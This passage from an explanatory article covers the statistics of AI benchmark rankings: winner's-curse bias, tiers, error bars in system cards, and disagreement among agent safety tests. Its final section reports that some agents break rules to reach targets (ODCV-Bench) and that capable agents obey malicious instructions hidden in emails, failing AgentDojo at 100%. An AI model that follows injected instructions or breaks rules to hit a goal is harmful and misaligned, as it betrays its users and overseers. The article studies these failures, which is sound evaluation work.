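| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

The bias exceeds one point on 7 of the 14 benchmarks and is largest on a test with 50 tasks. It shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Tau2 Telecom has a clear winner with a score of 98.3%, so scores near 100% do not always leave the ranking unresolved.

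On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, the estimated bias is 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of the new record holders may therefore have been no better than the models they replaced.

To check their method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half, chose the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's first score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the adjustment and 0.73 after. The adjustment does not cover variation from new responses or a second round of judging. That variation could be large in a safety ranking, where judges can disagree a lot.

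### Tiers instead of ranks

One way to avoid overstating small gaps is to group models into tiers instead of ranking each one separately. Xu and colleagues use their samples to calculate a range of plausible ranks for each model, covering at least 80% of its results. They put models in the same tier if their ranges all share at least one rank.

The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified, tied at 79.2%, came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-place model came first in 26.4%. The leading tier has 13 models when the ranges cover 80% of the results and would have 29 if they covered 99%, so the size of a tier means little unless readers know how it was defined.

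Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, used a different rule for a benchmark of 39 models for the German public sector. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each score, and their top tier contains every model whose interval overlaps the leader's:

| Task | Range of scores | Models in the top tier | Neighboring ranks with separate intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | 0.46–0.78 | 1 | 7 of 38 |
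| Answering questions | 0.49–0.70 | 16 | 2 of 38 |
| Extracting topics | 0.33–0.67 | 7 | 1 of 38 |
| All three combined | 0.43–0.70 | 10 | 6 of 38 |

These tasks measure performance rather than safety, but their results suggest that a test with 39 models may be able to separate only a few ranks. Even for summarizing, where one model is clearly the best, most models with adjacent ranks have overlapping intervals.

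Dalerci and colleagues suggest choosing among the 16 models in the top tier for answering questions by other criteria, such as energy use or transparency, without giving up quality. This goes slightly too far, because overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference (see the third section), and a paired comparison might remove some of the 16 from the tier. The mistake would matter more in a safety ranking, where a small gap near 100% can mean twice as many failures.

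### Checking the error bars in system cards

Developers also publish safety scores in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. These scores are often close to 100%, so their error bars matter a lot. Arawjo found that AI companies often don't label their error bars properly, but a reader who knows the number of prompts can still do a rough check.

Suppose a system card reports that a model responded safely 99.5% of the time, "± 0.1", on a test of 2,000 prompts. With one response per prompt, the standard error would be 0.16 points and the 95% interval would be ±0.31 points. The reported ±0.1 is too small to be either.

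The published interval matches a 95% interval for 20,000 independent responses. The developer may have collected ten responses per prompt and treated them as independent, which usually makes the interval too narrow, as the third section showed.

### A precise score on one test and the opposite rank on another

Even a clear lead may not carry over to another safety test. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared 12 models on four tests. AgentHarm asks the agent to carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide malicious instructions in the data the agent reads, such as emails. ODCV-Bench measures how often an agent breaks rules to reach a target. These are the unsafe rates for five of the models, where lower is safer:

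| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok was the least safe of the models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Chance cannot explain this reversal, because the 95% intervals for Grok and GPT-5.4 do not overlap on either AgentHarm or AgentDojo. On AgentHarm, the interval is 60–84% for Grok and 1–13% for GPT-5.4. On AgentDojo, it is 34–46% for Grok and 98–100% for GPT-5.4.

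Li and colleagues measured the agreement between the four rankings with *Kendall's W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. For the 11 models that completed every test, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of tests. They conclude that there is no evidence of agreement and that the tests may measure independent aspects of safety.

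Agreement is low partly because some tests barely separated the models. On InjecAgent, 10 of the 11 models had an unsafe rate of zero, and the other failed in 1 of 50 cases. On AgentHarm, ten models had rates between 4% and 20%, and their intervals all overlapped. Much of the ranking on these two tests is therefore ties or noise, which would lower W even if the tests measured the same thing. Large reversals such as Grok's are stronger evidence that the tests measure different things. GPT-5.4 was also the judge for AgentHarm, which may have affected its own score there.

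The rankings agreed much more closely within a single test. AgentDojo has five simulated workspaces, including a bank and a travel agency. The models ranked in similar orders in four of them, with Kendall's tau between 0.76 and 0.92. Only five models completed the fifth, too few for a reliable ranking.

Li and colleagues attribute the 100% rates on AgentDojo to capable agents following every instruction, including the hidden ones. A model can therefore refuse a user's harmful request and still obey a malicious email. HELM Safety and HELM AIR both rely heavily on direct harmful requests, which may be why they rank the same six models in the same order.
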